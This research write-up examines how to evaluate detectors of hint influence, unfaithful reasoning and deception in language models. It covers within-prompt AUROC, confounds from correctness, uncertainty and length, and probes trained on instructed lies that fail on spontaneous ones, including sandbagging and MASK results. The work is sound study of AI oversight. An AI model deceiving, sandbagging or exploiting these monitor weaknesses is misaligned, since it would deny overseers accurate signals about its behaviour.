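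With eight responses per problem, the probe's pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to the original result. When responses were compared only with others to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The probe had learned which problems were hard, but nothing measurable about whether a particular attempt was likely to succeed.

The within-problem score came from 22 of the 128 problems, because the model rarely failed on the others. Those 22 contained 94% of the failures, so the test covered most of the cases a detector would need to catch. The test could cover less of a hint dataset. If a model follows a hint almost always on some questions and almost never on others, few questions will have enough of both outcomes, and those few may not be typical.

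A probe can score near 0.50 within prompts even when the responses contain a signal, because training may have led it to rely on the prompt instead. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training a new probe, which removed most of the benefit of learning about the problem. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Much of the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. In two of them, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

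Other signals also separate questions better than they separate responses to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied scores based on how sharply a model's next-token probabilities favour a few tokens. Across five models and four such scores, every combination was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at identifying correct responses to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at the second task. A system could still use them to decide which questions need more attempts, but they would be unreliable for choosing which attempt to trust.

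### Averaging scores across prompts

After computing AUROC within each prompt, a researcher has to combine the results. Zhou and colleagues give every question equal weight. *LPDS* (2026), which measures how well difficulty scores predict a model's errors on variations of the same problem, instead weights each problem template by its number of positive-negative pairs. If prompts are weighted the same way, one with 25 positives and 25 negatives has a weight of 625, and one with 49 positives and 1 negative has a weight of 49.

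Weighting prompts equally measures performance on the typical prompt, but when all but one of a prompt's responses have the same label, that one response determines the prompt's whole score. Weighting by pairs gives steadier results that depend mostly on prompts with an even mix of labels. The choice made little difference in Bulut's data, where weighting by the number of failures gave 0.496 and weighting by pairs gave 0.515. With any weighting, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

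To estimate how much the prompt could predict, one convenient baseline scores each response by the share of positives among the other responses to its prompt. This baseline reached 0.981 on Bulut's pooled data, but within a prompt it always scores 0. If 30 of 50 responses are positive, each positive has 29 positives among the other 49, while each negative has 30, so every negative ranks above every positive. The right reference value for a prompt-only detector is still 0.50.

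### Why the final answer gives the label away

The obvious way to get both hint-influence labels from one prompt is to sample many responses to it. In the earlier Reddit anecdote example, 24 of 50 responses agreed with the user's suggestion. Ivanova and colleagues drop the other 26, but keeping them as negatives would make the labels for that prompt almost perfectly balanced.

If the labels depend only on whether the final answer matches the suggestion, a detector could get every label right by checking for that match, without using the reasoning. A person could tell whether the model agreed with the user in the same way. Within-prompt AUROC would be 1.0, but it wouldn't measure how well the detector identifies influence.

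Within-prompt AUROC cannot be computed on only the responses that end in the hinted answer. The labelling rules give all such responses to one prompt the same label, so no prompt has both a motivated and an aligned response to compare.

| Comparison | What the two responses share | What a detector can use instead of influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the hint or didn't, one hinted prompt | Question and hint | Whether the final answer matches the hint |
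| Motivated or aligned, different questions | Agreement with the hint | Which questions are susceptible; the model's own preference |
| Motivated or aligned, one question with different hints | Question and agreement with the hint | The model's own preference |
| With or without the hint, one question | Question and final answer | Any trace of the hint, even if it changed nothing |

Mirtaheri and Belkin hint at every option of every question, so their data would allow the comparison in the third row. Scoring only pairs of responses to the same question would remove the effects of the question's subject and difficulty, and would be a useful addition to their pooled scores. A detector could still succeed by identifying which option the model prefers.

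Comparing responses to the same prompt can still be useful when their answers differ. For another task, Ivanova and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B at least 200 times on each question, mostly moral dilemmas, and tested whether detectors could identify responses that reached the less common answer. They used 15 common and 15 uncommon responses per question, matched for length. A detector can't do this task just by reading the answer, because nothing in the question shows which answer Qwen usually gives. Most methods scored close to chance. When the prompt contains a hint, however, it shows which answer to look for, so the comparison is trivial for any detector that can recover the hinted option.

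### Cutting the response before the answer

A researcher could also stop each response before it reveals the answer. Kirin did this for the related task of predicting whether a small model would solve logic questions correctly. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

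That result comes from 73 pairs, so the margin of error is at least ten percentage points. The full set had 1,164 questions, but only some were held out for testing, and many questions don't produce both a correct and an incorrect response that meet the conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model nearly always gets right, the same test was inconclusive. A language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe on the logic questions, so the signal was probably visible in the text.

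Where a response is cut matters. Kirin's earlier tests cut each response just before the line that gives the final answer. In an audit of 1,557 responses, 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line. A hint experiment would need the same check, because the chosen option is often clear long before a chain of thought ends.

For hints, a detector could use the early reasoning to predict which responses to one prompt will end in the hinted answer, say B. It couldn't rely on the prompt, which is the same for every response, or on the answer, which hasn't been given yet. But it would be looking for signs that the model is leaning towards B, which can happen simply because B looks right. Predicting B would therefore amount to detecting influence only on questions where the model almost never answers B without the hint.

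### Matching hinted and unhinted responses

The last row of the table comes closest to holding everything else constant. The researcher compares responses to the same question that end in the same answer, some written with the hint and some without it:

1. Sample the question many times with the hint and many times without it.
2. Keep only the responses that end in the hinted answer, and remove any that mention the hint.
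3. Hide the hint from the detector, by giving it only the text of the response or by running the response through the model again after the unhinted question.
4. Compute AUROC only over pairs that have one hinted and one unhinted response to the same question.

A classifier cannot use the question or the final answer to tell the responses in such a pair apart. A score above 0.50 therefore means that the hint changed how the model wrote the response.

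*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a similar test in which a classifier has to tell which of two system prompts produced a response. One baseline is a language model that receives both system prompts, the question and the response. It judges each response twice, with the system prompts in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second option. The same precaution would suit a monitor that chooses between a hinted and an unhinted prompt.

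That test also combines the scores of 10 or 30 responses, so traces too faint to detect in one response can add up. A hint experiment could combine scores in the same way to establish that a hint leaves a trace, but this wouldn't show that a detector can judge a single response, as hint-influence detection requires.

A perfect score in the matched comparison would show only that the detector can find a trace of the hint. In the earlier example with rates of 20% and 80%, if the hint never changes an answer from B to something else, a quarter of the hinted B responses would have ended in B anyway. A detector that flagged only the other three quarters, whose answers the hint changed, would have an AUROC of 0.75 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.875. A detector that found traces of the hint in every hinted response would score 1.0. The trace could be as minor as the less frequent use of "Wait" that Macar and colleagues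 found in hinted responses.

A control like the one suggested for the maths probes can help to show whether the detector is picking up the hint's influence or only a trace of the hint. The researcher repeats the comparison on questions where the model almost always gives the hinted answer, with or without the hint. If the detector does well only on questions where the hint often changes the answer, it is more likely to be detecting influence, although hints might also leave clearer traces when the model is unsure.

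### What matching costs

Matching requires unhinted responses that give the hinted answer, and these are rarest where the hint has the most effect. For their user-opinion task, Ivanova and colleagues take positives only from anecdotes where the model gives the suggested answer in under 15% of unhinted responses, or at most seven of the 50 samples per anecdote. Their 159 positive anecdotes yield 4,058 sycophantic responses but at most 1,113 unhinted matches, and probably far fewer.

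An anecdote with 24 hinted responses and seven unhinted ones gives a rough AUROC estimate. If the true value were 0.50, the estimate could easily fall between 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging over many anecdotes reduces the error, but anecdotes can't be included if none of their unhinted responses give the suggested answer. The researcher can sample more unhinted responses, but if the model gives that answer 2% of the time, getting ten matches will take about 500 samples.

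Choosing questions with more matches weakens the test in a different way. The next table assumes 50 unhinted samples, a model that gives the hinted answer 90% of the time with the hint, and a hint that never pushes it away from that answer:

| Hinted answer without the hint | Unhinted matches | Hinted answers that owe it to the hint | AUROC of a perfect influence detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
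| 2% | 1 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 5 | 89% | 0.94 |
| 30% | 15 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 25 | 44% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 40 | 11% | 0.56 |

Questions with an unhinted rate of 10% to 30% look like a reasonable compromise. The hint influences most of the hinted answers to these questions, and a few hundred unhinted samples will include enough matches. The results may not carry over to questions where the model would never choose the hinted answer without the hint, which is where the hint's influence is clearest.

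This design cannot be used with greedy decoding, which produces only one response per prompt. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's data, a response is motivated if its single unhinted counterpart ended in a different answer, so only the aligned responses, where the hint changed nothing, have a match. To use matching, Mirtaheri and Belkin would have to sample each question repeatedly with and without the hint.

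## Checking for correctness, uncertainty and length

If every response to a prompt has the same label, researchers can only compare responses with different labels across questions, which vary in difficulty. On hard questions, models tend to be more susceptible to hints, and they also tend to give more wrong answers, express more uncertainty and write longer chains of thought. A detector that uses only the response can therefore score well by measuring how hard the question was. Researchers can measure correctness, uncertainty and length directly and check how much of the detector's score each one explains.

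### When correctness gives the label away

If a hint always names a wrong answer, every response that follows it is wrong, while a response that ignores it is wrong only if the model makes its own mistake. Suppose the model gets 80% of questions right when it ignores the hint. A classifier that uses only whether the answer is correct ranks 80% of positive-negative pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. If the model gets 92% right, the AUROC is 0.96.

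Ivanova and colleagues encountered this problem while designing the Stanford-professor task. When they allowed hints to wrong answers, monitors could exceed an AUROC of 0.96 because they often only needed to check whether the answer was right. They therefore made every hint point to the correct answer.

In the exam-question version of the data, correctness can still reveal some negatives. Negative responses give the model's usual unhinted answer, which may be a mistake that the model repeats despite the professor's hint. Every wrong answer in the dataset is then a negative. Difficulty also remains a clue, because the questions with high switch rates are still the ones the model finds hard. A monitor could solve the question itself, judge that Qwen3-32B would have struggled with it, and flag the response. The redesigned task also excludes misleading hints, which are the most likely to do harm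 in practice.

Mehta, by contrast, used only hints to wrong options, because a correct answer after a correct hint wouldn't show whether the model knew the answer or took it from the hint. This suits measuring how often models follow hints, but it would make the data a poor test of a detector. Choosing the hinted wrong option also doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model in each case. A model that gets 20% of four-option questions wrong, with its errors spread evenly, would pick any given wrong option about 7% of the time without a hint.

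Hinting at every option, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, probably doesn't remove the problem either. In aligned responses, the model gives the same answer it would give without a hint, so it is right about as often as usual. In motivated responses, it switches to another option, which is usually wrong. Suppose the model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows all hints equally often. Then 70% of aligned responses are correct, compared with 10% of motivated ones, and a classifier using only correctness would get an AUROC of 0.80. The figure would be lower if the model followed correct hints more often than wrong ones. Their monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the question, so it could have got part of its score by solving it.

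### Scoring correct and incorrect answers separately

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* measures how much correctness contributes to a related task. In its main dataset, FaithCoT-Bench, which has no hints, human annotators judged whether each chain of thought was the real basis for the model's answer. The analysis covers 1,303 responses from four models. The annotators judged the reasoning unfaithful in 45% of the responses with incorrect answers and 14% of those with correct answers.

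Angdembay and colleagues compared several ways of detecting the unfaithful responses:

- Step removal measures how much the probability of the final answer changes when they delete one step of the reasoning.
- Prefix instability measures how much the model's leaning between the answers shifts from each step to the next.
- Unsupported steps counts the steps that don't follow from the question and earlier steps, according to a separate language model.
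- The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates unfaithfulness from 0 to 100 given the question and the response, but not the correct answer.

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | Incorrect answers only | Correct answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrectness alone | 0.696 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
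| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The judge's scores cover all 1,303 responses, and the others cover the 633 that had every measurement. On the full set, incorrectness alone scores 0.703, about 0.08 below the judge. No other signal scores higher than incorrectness.

None of the metrics was detectably above chance on incorrect answers, but the intervals reach about 0.60, so a weak signal is still possible. The judge detects something besides correctness, because correctness is constant within each group and can't help it there. But its score of 0.679 on incorrect answers pools four models, and its score within each model is only 0.60 to 0.66, so some of the pooled score probably comes from differences between the models. How much lower the judge scores on incorrect answers than on correct ones also depends on the subject. On algebra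 problems, it scored 0.880 on incorrect answers and 0.905 on correct ones.

The step-removal result suggests that difficulty affects the metrics too. The metric's designers expected removing a step to matter more in faithful reasoning, but here it mattered more in unfaithful reasoning, so the metric scores 0.349 when used as intended. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. If so, easy questions would get low scores on this metric even when the reasoning is faithful.

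The annotators could probably tell whether an answer was right, and this may have influenced their judgements. The 0.696 may therefore be due as much to the annotation as to the models. Researchers who compute hint labels from answers avoid this bias, but they still need to check whether correctness predicts the labels.

### Measuring uncertainty by forcing an answer

Ivanova and colleagues worried that their sycophancy labels might reflect "nudged uncertainty". The model might simply be unsure, so that the user's opinion tips the balance without any distinctly sycophantic reasoning. To check this, they measured the model's uncertainty throughout the chain of thought:

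1. Cut off the chain of thought at the end of a sentence.
2. Add "So, the answer is:" and end the reasoning there.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each answer letter as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the result, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
5. Do the same at the end of each sentence in the chain of thought.

With two options, the entropy is 0.69 if the model is split evenly, 0.33 if it leans 90 to 10, and 0.06 if it leans 99 to 1. With four options, the maximum is 1.39.

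The wording of the added phrase makes some difference. Ivanova and colleagues tried five versions on five science questions and found a mean rank correlation of 0.62 between the resulting curves. They call the curves broadly robust, but a correlation that low means the points in the reasoning that appear most uncertain can quite often change from one phrase to another.

Sycophantic responses had higher average entropy throughout the reasoning, and a baseline that used only entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. The post describes this as an out-of-distribution result, which would mean it comes from a second task, judging whether Reddit comments are sarcastic. The figure caption doesn't identify the dataset.

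Ivanova and colleagues describe the entropy baseline as competitive with their best methods. On the original anecdotes, the best monitor had a g-mean² of 0.825 and the linear probe 0.809. These scores can't be compared directly with the baseline's AUROC of 0.83. If entropy were normally distributed in both classes with the same spread, that AUROC would correspond to a g-mean² of about 0.56, so the detectors may do considerably better than entropy on the anecdotes. Reporting both measures for entropy on both datasets would show whether they do.

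### Whether uncertainty is a confound

If a user's opinion tips an unsure model towards an answer, that still counts as hint influence, because the model wouldn't have given the answer otherwise. So uncertainty doesn't make the labels wrong. Whether a detector should use it depends on where the uncertainty comes from:

- The question may leave the model unsure with or without the hint. Entropy then measures susceptibility, and a detector that relies on it is benefiting from prompt leakage.
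- The hint may make the model unsure by contradicting the answer it was heading towards. Entropy is then part of the hint's effect, and a detector can reasonably use it.

Switching answers can raise entropy by itself. If the model starts by favouring one answer and gradually moves to the other, it passes through a point where neither is clearly more likely. The higher average entropy throughout the reasoning doesn't rule this out, because different responses may switch at different points.

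Another result from the testbed points to the question as the source. When the task was to identify responses with unusual answers, a classifier that used the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of entropy had a g-mean² of about 0.25, no better than guessing. The data for that task had equal numbers of common and unusual answers to each question, so knowing which questions left the model unsure couldn't help. In the sycophancy data, positives and negatives come from different anecdotes, so knowing which anecdotes left the model unsure could help. The tasks differ in other ways, though, so this is only suggestive.

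A more direct test would measure entropy in the unhinted responses to the same questions. If unhinted entropy predicts the labels as well as hinted entropy does, the baseline probably measures susceptibility. Any rise in entropy when the researcher adds the hint is an effect of the hint.

The source of the uncertainty also affects which measurement to control for. Controlling for entropy in the hinted response could remove part of the effect the detector is supposed to find. Average unhinted entropy is safer to control for, because the hint can't have affected it.

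### Matching responses by length

A probe could also rely on the length of the reasoning instead of detecting hint influence. Hard questions may lead to long chains of thought, but a hint may also shorten the reasoning by giving the model an answer to aim for, or lengthen it by giving the model an answer to argue against. A probe can pick up on length indirectly. The SAE probe, for example, keeps each feature's highest value across the sequence, and a longer response has more chances to produce a high value.

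To control for length, researchers can sort responses into bins and use equal numbers of positives and negatives from each bin. With wide bins, the two classes can still differ somewhat in length, since a 510-word response and a 990-word response fall into the same 500-word bin. In a task about whether a chain of thought is unusually long for its prompt, Ivanova and colleagues therefore also paired responses of similar length within each bin. The average difference in length between the two classes fell to 2.4% on the main test set. However, pairing excludes responses without a close match, which are often the longest and shortest ones.

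Ivanova and colleagues describe length controls for four of their tasks, but not for the user-opinion or professor-hint tasks. A classifier that uses only length would show whether those two tasks need such controls.

Length can also explain the success of a measure that seems unrelated to it. In *Two Regimes*, the number of unsupported steps separated faithful from unfaithful responses moderately well when the answer was correct. But longer responses have more steps that could lack support. When Angdembay and colleagues used the fraction of unsupported steps instead, the AUROC fell to 0.528, close to chance. Adjusting for length affected step removal much less, lowering its AUROC on correct answers only from 0.667 to 0.643.

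### Measuring what the detector adds

A researcher can check all three variables with the same procedure:

1. Record correctness, average entropy and length for every response.
2. Train a small classifier on each variable alone, and another on all three, with the same training and test questions as the detector.
3. Divide the test responses into groups with similar values of a variable, and compute the detector's AUROC within each group.
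4. Add the detector's score to the classifier that uses all three variables, and measure the improvement on new questions.

Dividing the responses by several variables at once soon leaves too few in each group. Two levels of correctness, five of entropy and five of length make 50 groups, while the user-opinion test set has only 55 anecdotes. The researcher can instead combine the three variables into one predicted probability of a positive label and divide the responses by that. This method is only as good as the prediction, so it's worth checking that the individual variables no longer predict the label within each group.

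The same method can show what one detector adds to another. Angdembay and colleagues compared the judge with a linear probe on 144 of Llama's responses with incorrect answers. The judge had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656, and their scores were almost uncorrelated. Averaging the scores gave an AUROC of 0.699, so the probe picked up some information that the judge missed. Correctness can't explain the improvement, but length, difficulty or subject might.

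### What a permutation test rules out

Researchers often support a probe's score with a label-permutation test. They shuffle the labels at random, train and score the probe again, and repeat this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling the labels is useful when chance could have produced the result. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Qwen to identify unfaithful responses among incorrect answers, and the best layer had an AUROC of 0.616. Because they reported the best layer, they also took the best layer after each shuffle. Shuffled labels did at least as well about a third of the time (p = 0.32).

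A low p-value shows that the features predict the label, but not why. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the responses, including those due to length or difficulty. If hint-influenced responses are longer, a probe that measures only length will easily score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

A restricted permutation can test for a signal beyond a known confound. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) applies this method to medical classifiers. The researcher shuffles labels only among cases with the same value of the confound, such as patients in the same age group. Shuffling this way preserves the link between age and diagnosis, so the scores on the shuffled labels show how well a classifier can do through age alone.

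In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the disease had no effect on the features, but a confound affected them and was correlated with the diagnosis. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.75. Scores after restricted shuffling were in the same range (p = 0.59), so there was no evidence that the classifier had detected the disease. In another simulation, the classifier scored 0.98, while scores after restricted shuffling were around 0.9 (p < 0.0001), so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as the confound.

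For hint detection, a researcher could group questions by their unhinted entropy and shuffle labels among the questions in each group. The labels of all the responses to a question should move together. Each group has to cover a narrow range of entropy, since any differences that remain within a group can still help the detector.

The average score after restricted shuffling is not a reliable estimate of the confound's contribution. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) found in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that when confounding exists, the estimate is unbiased only if confounding explains the whole association between features and labels. Otherwise, some real signal survives the shuffle, because labels shuffled among similar cases still tend to match the original ones.

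For example, suppose that in a simple linear model the confound has an effect of 0.3 on a feature, the label has an effect of 0.4 on the same feature, and the confound and the label have a correlation of 0.5. The confound contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the association between the feature and the label. After restricted shuffling, the average association is 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from the total association would understate the real signal by 0.10.

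### What control tasks measure

Control tasks address a different worry, that a powerful probe might memorise its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

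Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, since it could have memorised which words usually belong to which class.

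Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table of words and labels solves the control task almost perfectly, except for words that never appeared in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So the control measures both how much a probe can memorise and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

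For hint data, the closest equivalent is to assign each question a random label that all its responses share. If the training and test questions are different, no detector could beat chance on this control, because it could not have learned the test questions' labels. The researcher would have to test on new responses to the training questions, or assign random labels to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as the subject.

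A probe can have high selectivity just because another property predicts the same label, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose influenced responses are usually longer, and a linear probe identifies them with 90% accuracy by measuring length alone. Random labels have no link to length, so the probe might get 50% on the control. Its selectivity would be 40 points, even though it had learned nothing about hint influence.

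## Labels that come from an instruction in the prompt

Random labels can't expose a shortcut that researchers create when they produce the positive examples. Spontaneous lies and rationalisations are hard to collect and verify, so researchers often tell a model to lie, or to justify a given answer, and use its ordinary responses as negatives. Only the prompts for the positives then contain the instruction. A classifier that recognises the instruction gets an AUROC of 1.0, whatever the responses contain.

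Much of the evidence about this shortcut comes from lie detection, where such training data is common. Research on reasoning has the same problem when researchers produce "rationalised" chains of thought by instructing the model to rationalise.

### Models that don't follow an instruction to lie

One test is to look at cases where the model received the instruction but didn't obey it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a system prompt calling for honest answers and once under a prompt calling for false ones. Linear probes on the last token of the response separated the two sets of responses with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

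But 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct. Kumar therefore computed the score separately for the responses that really were false and the ones that weren't:

| Model | AUROC, model lied as instructed | AUROC, model answered correctly anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state of a model under a deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeds. If someone used the probe to catch false answers and set the threshold low enough to flag every instructed response, 29% to 41% of those flags would be wrong.

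The two groups add up to 400 responses for each model, which is the whole test set, although only half of it should be deceptive, so the counts must somehow include the honest responses. A bigger problem is that the table can't show whether the probe scores actual lies higher than correct answers given under the same instruction. Both groups could rank above nearly all honest responses and still differ from each other, and only an AUROC between the two instructed groups would show that difference.

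The response activations these probes use can carry information about the instruction. A TF-IDF classifier given only the response text scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so the wording of the answers revealed little about the label. Kumar interprets the gap between this classifier and the probes as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that are less visible in the text. However, a probe that only recovered the system prompt would produce the same gap. To avoid this confound, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, but later layers also carry prompt information.

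Kumar also notes that the result fits a probe for intent to deceive. A model can try to lie and fail. If it wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may answer "Canberra" when told to lie. Different detectors should treat such cases differently:

| Case | Instruction detector | Intent detector | False-answer detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to lie, and lies | Flags | Flags | Flags |
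| Told to lie, tries, but is right by mistake | Flags | Flags | Doesn't flag |
| Told to lie, ignores this and answers truthfully | Flags | Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag |
| Lies with no instruction | Doesn't flag | Flags | Flags |
| Honest mistake with no instruction | Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag | Flags |

The correct answers in Kumar's data mix the second and third rows. The models' answers under the honest prompt could help separate them. If a model answers a question correctly under both prompts, it probably ignored the instruction to lie. If it answers incorrectly under the honest prompt but correctly under the deceptive one, it may have tried to lie and failed. A probe for intent should score responses in the second case much higher than those in the first.

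### The wording of the instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) studies probes whose training examples differ only in the instruction. The method, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), pairs one factual statement with two system prompts. The standard prompts tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers insert the statement as the model's response, then train a probe on the activations at the response tokens to predict which system prompt preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

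The response text is identical in both classes, so a text classifier without the prompt would score exactly 0.50. The probe can only learn how the system prompt changes later activations. Natarajan and colleagues argue that this change represents the model's intent to deceive. It could also represent the role the prompt describes, or the word "deceptive". The model hasn't decided to deceive anyone in these examples, because the researchers wrote its response.

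To find out which design choices matter, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated this on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of response tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

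These percentages depend on the range of options in the comparison. For Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model, while their prompts included many ways of describing honesty and deception. They also wrote seven control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive. If those were part of the comparison, they would have increased the share due to the prompt. Still, one would expect this result from probes that learn a particular instruction, because a probe that detected a general representation of deception should depend less on how the researchers described it.

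The probes then faced ten datasets in which Gemma had written its own responses. Four of them show the range:

| Test data | Standard prompts | Best prompts for this dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing Game, where the prompt explicitly asks for lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
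| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The MASK benchmark pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. On the known facts in MASK, the standard probe did worse than chance, scoring the honest response as more deceptive than the lie in most pairs. The same probe was almost perfect on prompts with an explicit instruction to lie.

The scores in the last column are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best prompts after seeing the results on each dataset. When they picked one pair of prompts using separate validation data and used it on every dataset, the mean rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that choosing a prompt in advance to match the type of deception can also work, if the type is known.

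Kumar found a similar failure in the 27B probe, which scored 1.00 on instructed lies but 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on MASK. Kumar's explanation is that different kinds of deception occupy different regions of the model's activations. But the datasets also use different prompts, so a probe that had learned to detect one instruction could fail in the same way.

If a probe responds to the kind of prompt that accompanies deception, it should also flag honest responses to similar prompts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes, one trained on instruction pairs and one on role-play. Every example in their stress tests was honest, so every flag was a false positive. They interpret the results as evidence that such probes often depend on surface features, and list role-play framing, villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary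 and negative sentiment as likely triggers. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction-pair probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

### Pooling instructed and spontaneous lies

A dataset can also contain both kinds of positive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to decide which responses a more expensive, more reliable labeller should check. For one version of their training data, the researchers had Llama models write a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt. Because the models rarely lied without encouragement, the researchers added one of four instructions to the system prompt, such as "Please be deceptive in your response." Even so, 27% to 29% of the deceptive responses came from runs without such an instruction.

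This design avoids two of the problems above. First, GPT-4o-mini checked that each deceptive response was deceptive, which removes most cases of non-compliance. Second, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the instruction only to generate responses, and both responses in a pair answer the same original prompt. A probe run on a response after that prompt therefore can't recover the instruction from its context.

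The instruction can still leave traces in the writing. Llama 70B's deceptive responses averaged 242 tokens and its truthful ones 291. Several of the published deceptive responses contain stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice, while the truthful responses to the same prompts have none. One truthful reply from an 8B model trained with this method opened with a stage direction about its tone, and the detector gave it a score of 0.796. Two deceptive replies from the same setup scored 0.246 and 0.408. A detector that had learned to recognise theatrical writing would give scores like these, but three examples are weak evidence, especially since training may have taught the model to lie in ways that score low.

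A pooled score can hide the difference between the two kinds of lie. If both are compared with the same truthful responses, and *u* is the share of lies that had no instruction, then

pooled AUROC = (1 − *u*) × AUROC on instructed lies + *u* × AUROC on spontaneous lies

Suppose *u* is 0.28 and the detector separates instructed lies perfectly:

| AUROC on spontaneous lies | Pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- |
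| 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 |

A detector that can't recognise spontaneous lies at all therefore still scores 0.86. The left-hand column gives the relevant figure for using the detector on models that haven't been told to lie.

### Instructed reasoning and human labels

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compares two ways of producing rationalised reasoning. One is the hint method described earlier, in which an unmentioned hint turns a wrong answer into the right one. In the other, the model either solves a maths problem step by step or is given the correct answer and instructed to write convincing reasoning that leads to it. Angdembay and colleagues kept the ordinary solutions only if they were correct, so both classes end in the right answer. As with the hints, they removed the instruction before computing the activations.

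Probes could identify the instructed reasoning in all seven open-weight models tested. AUROC on held-out data ranged from 0.809 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.558 for a small DeepSeek model with only 81 responses. Surface features of style had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.67.

These labels don't represent hint influence as defined here. The same problems appear in both classes, and the model had usually solved each one by itself at least once, so it would often have given the same answer without the instruction. The classes differ in whether the model received the answer in advance, and a probe can detect that difference even when receiving the answer changed nothing.

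Angdembay and colleagues then tested both kinds of probe on the human-annotated responses in FaithCoT-Bench, again scoring correct and incorrect answers separately. The AUROCs here are averages over all layers:

| Model | Training data | Tested on incorrect answers | Tested on correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructed, maths | 0.431 | 0.557 (p = 0.116) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hint-induced, maths | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.555 (p = 0.108) |
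| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instructed, maths | Not reported | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hint-induced, maths | 0.484 (p = 0.741) | 0.425 (p = 0.930) |

The instructed probes didn't transfer detectably in either model. The hint-induced probe transferred in Llama, but only to incorrect answers. That result remains significant after correcting for testing two models (p = 0.034). Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because a probe trained on the same hint labels but given only the question scored 0.413 on the annotated data. A text classifier trained on the hint-induced responses scored 0.476.

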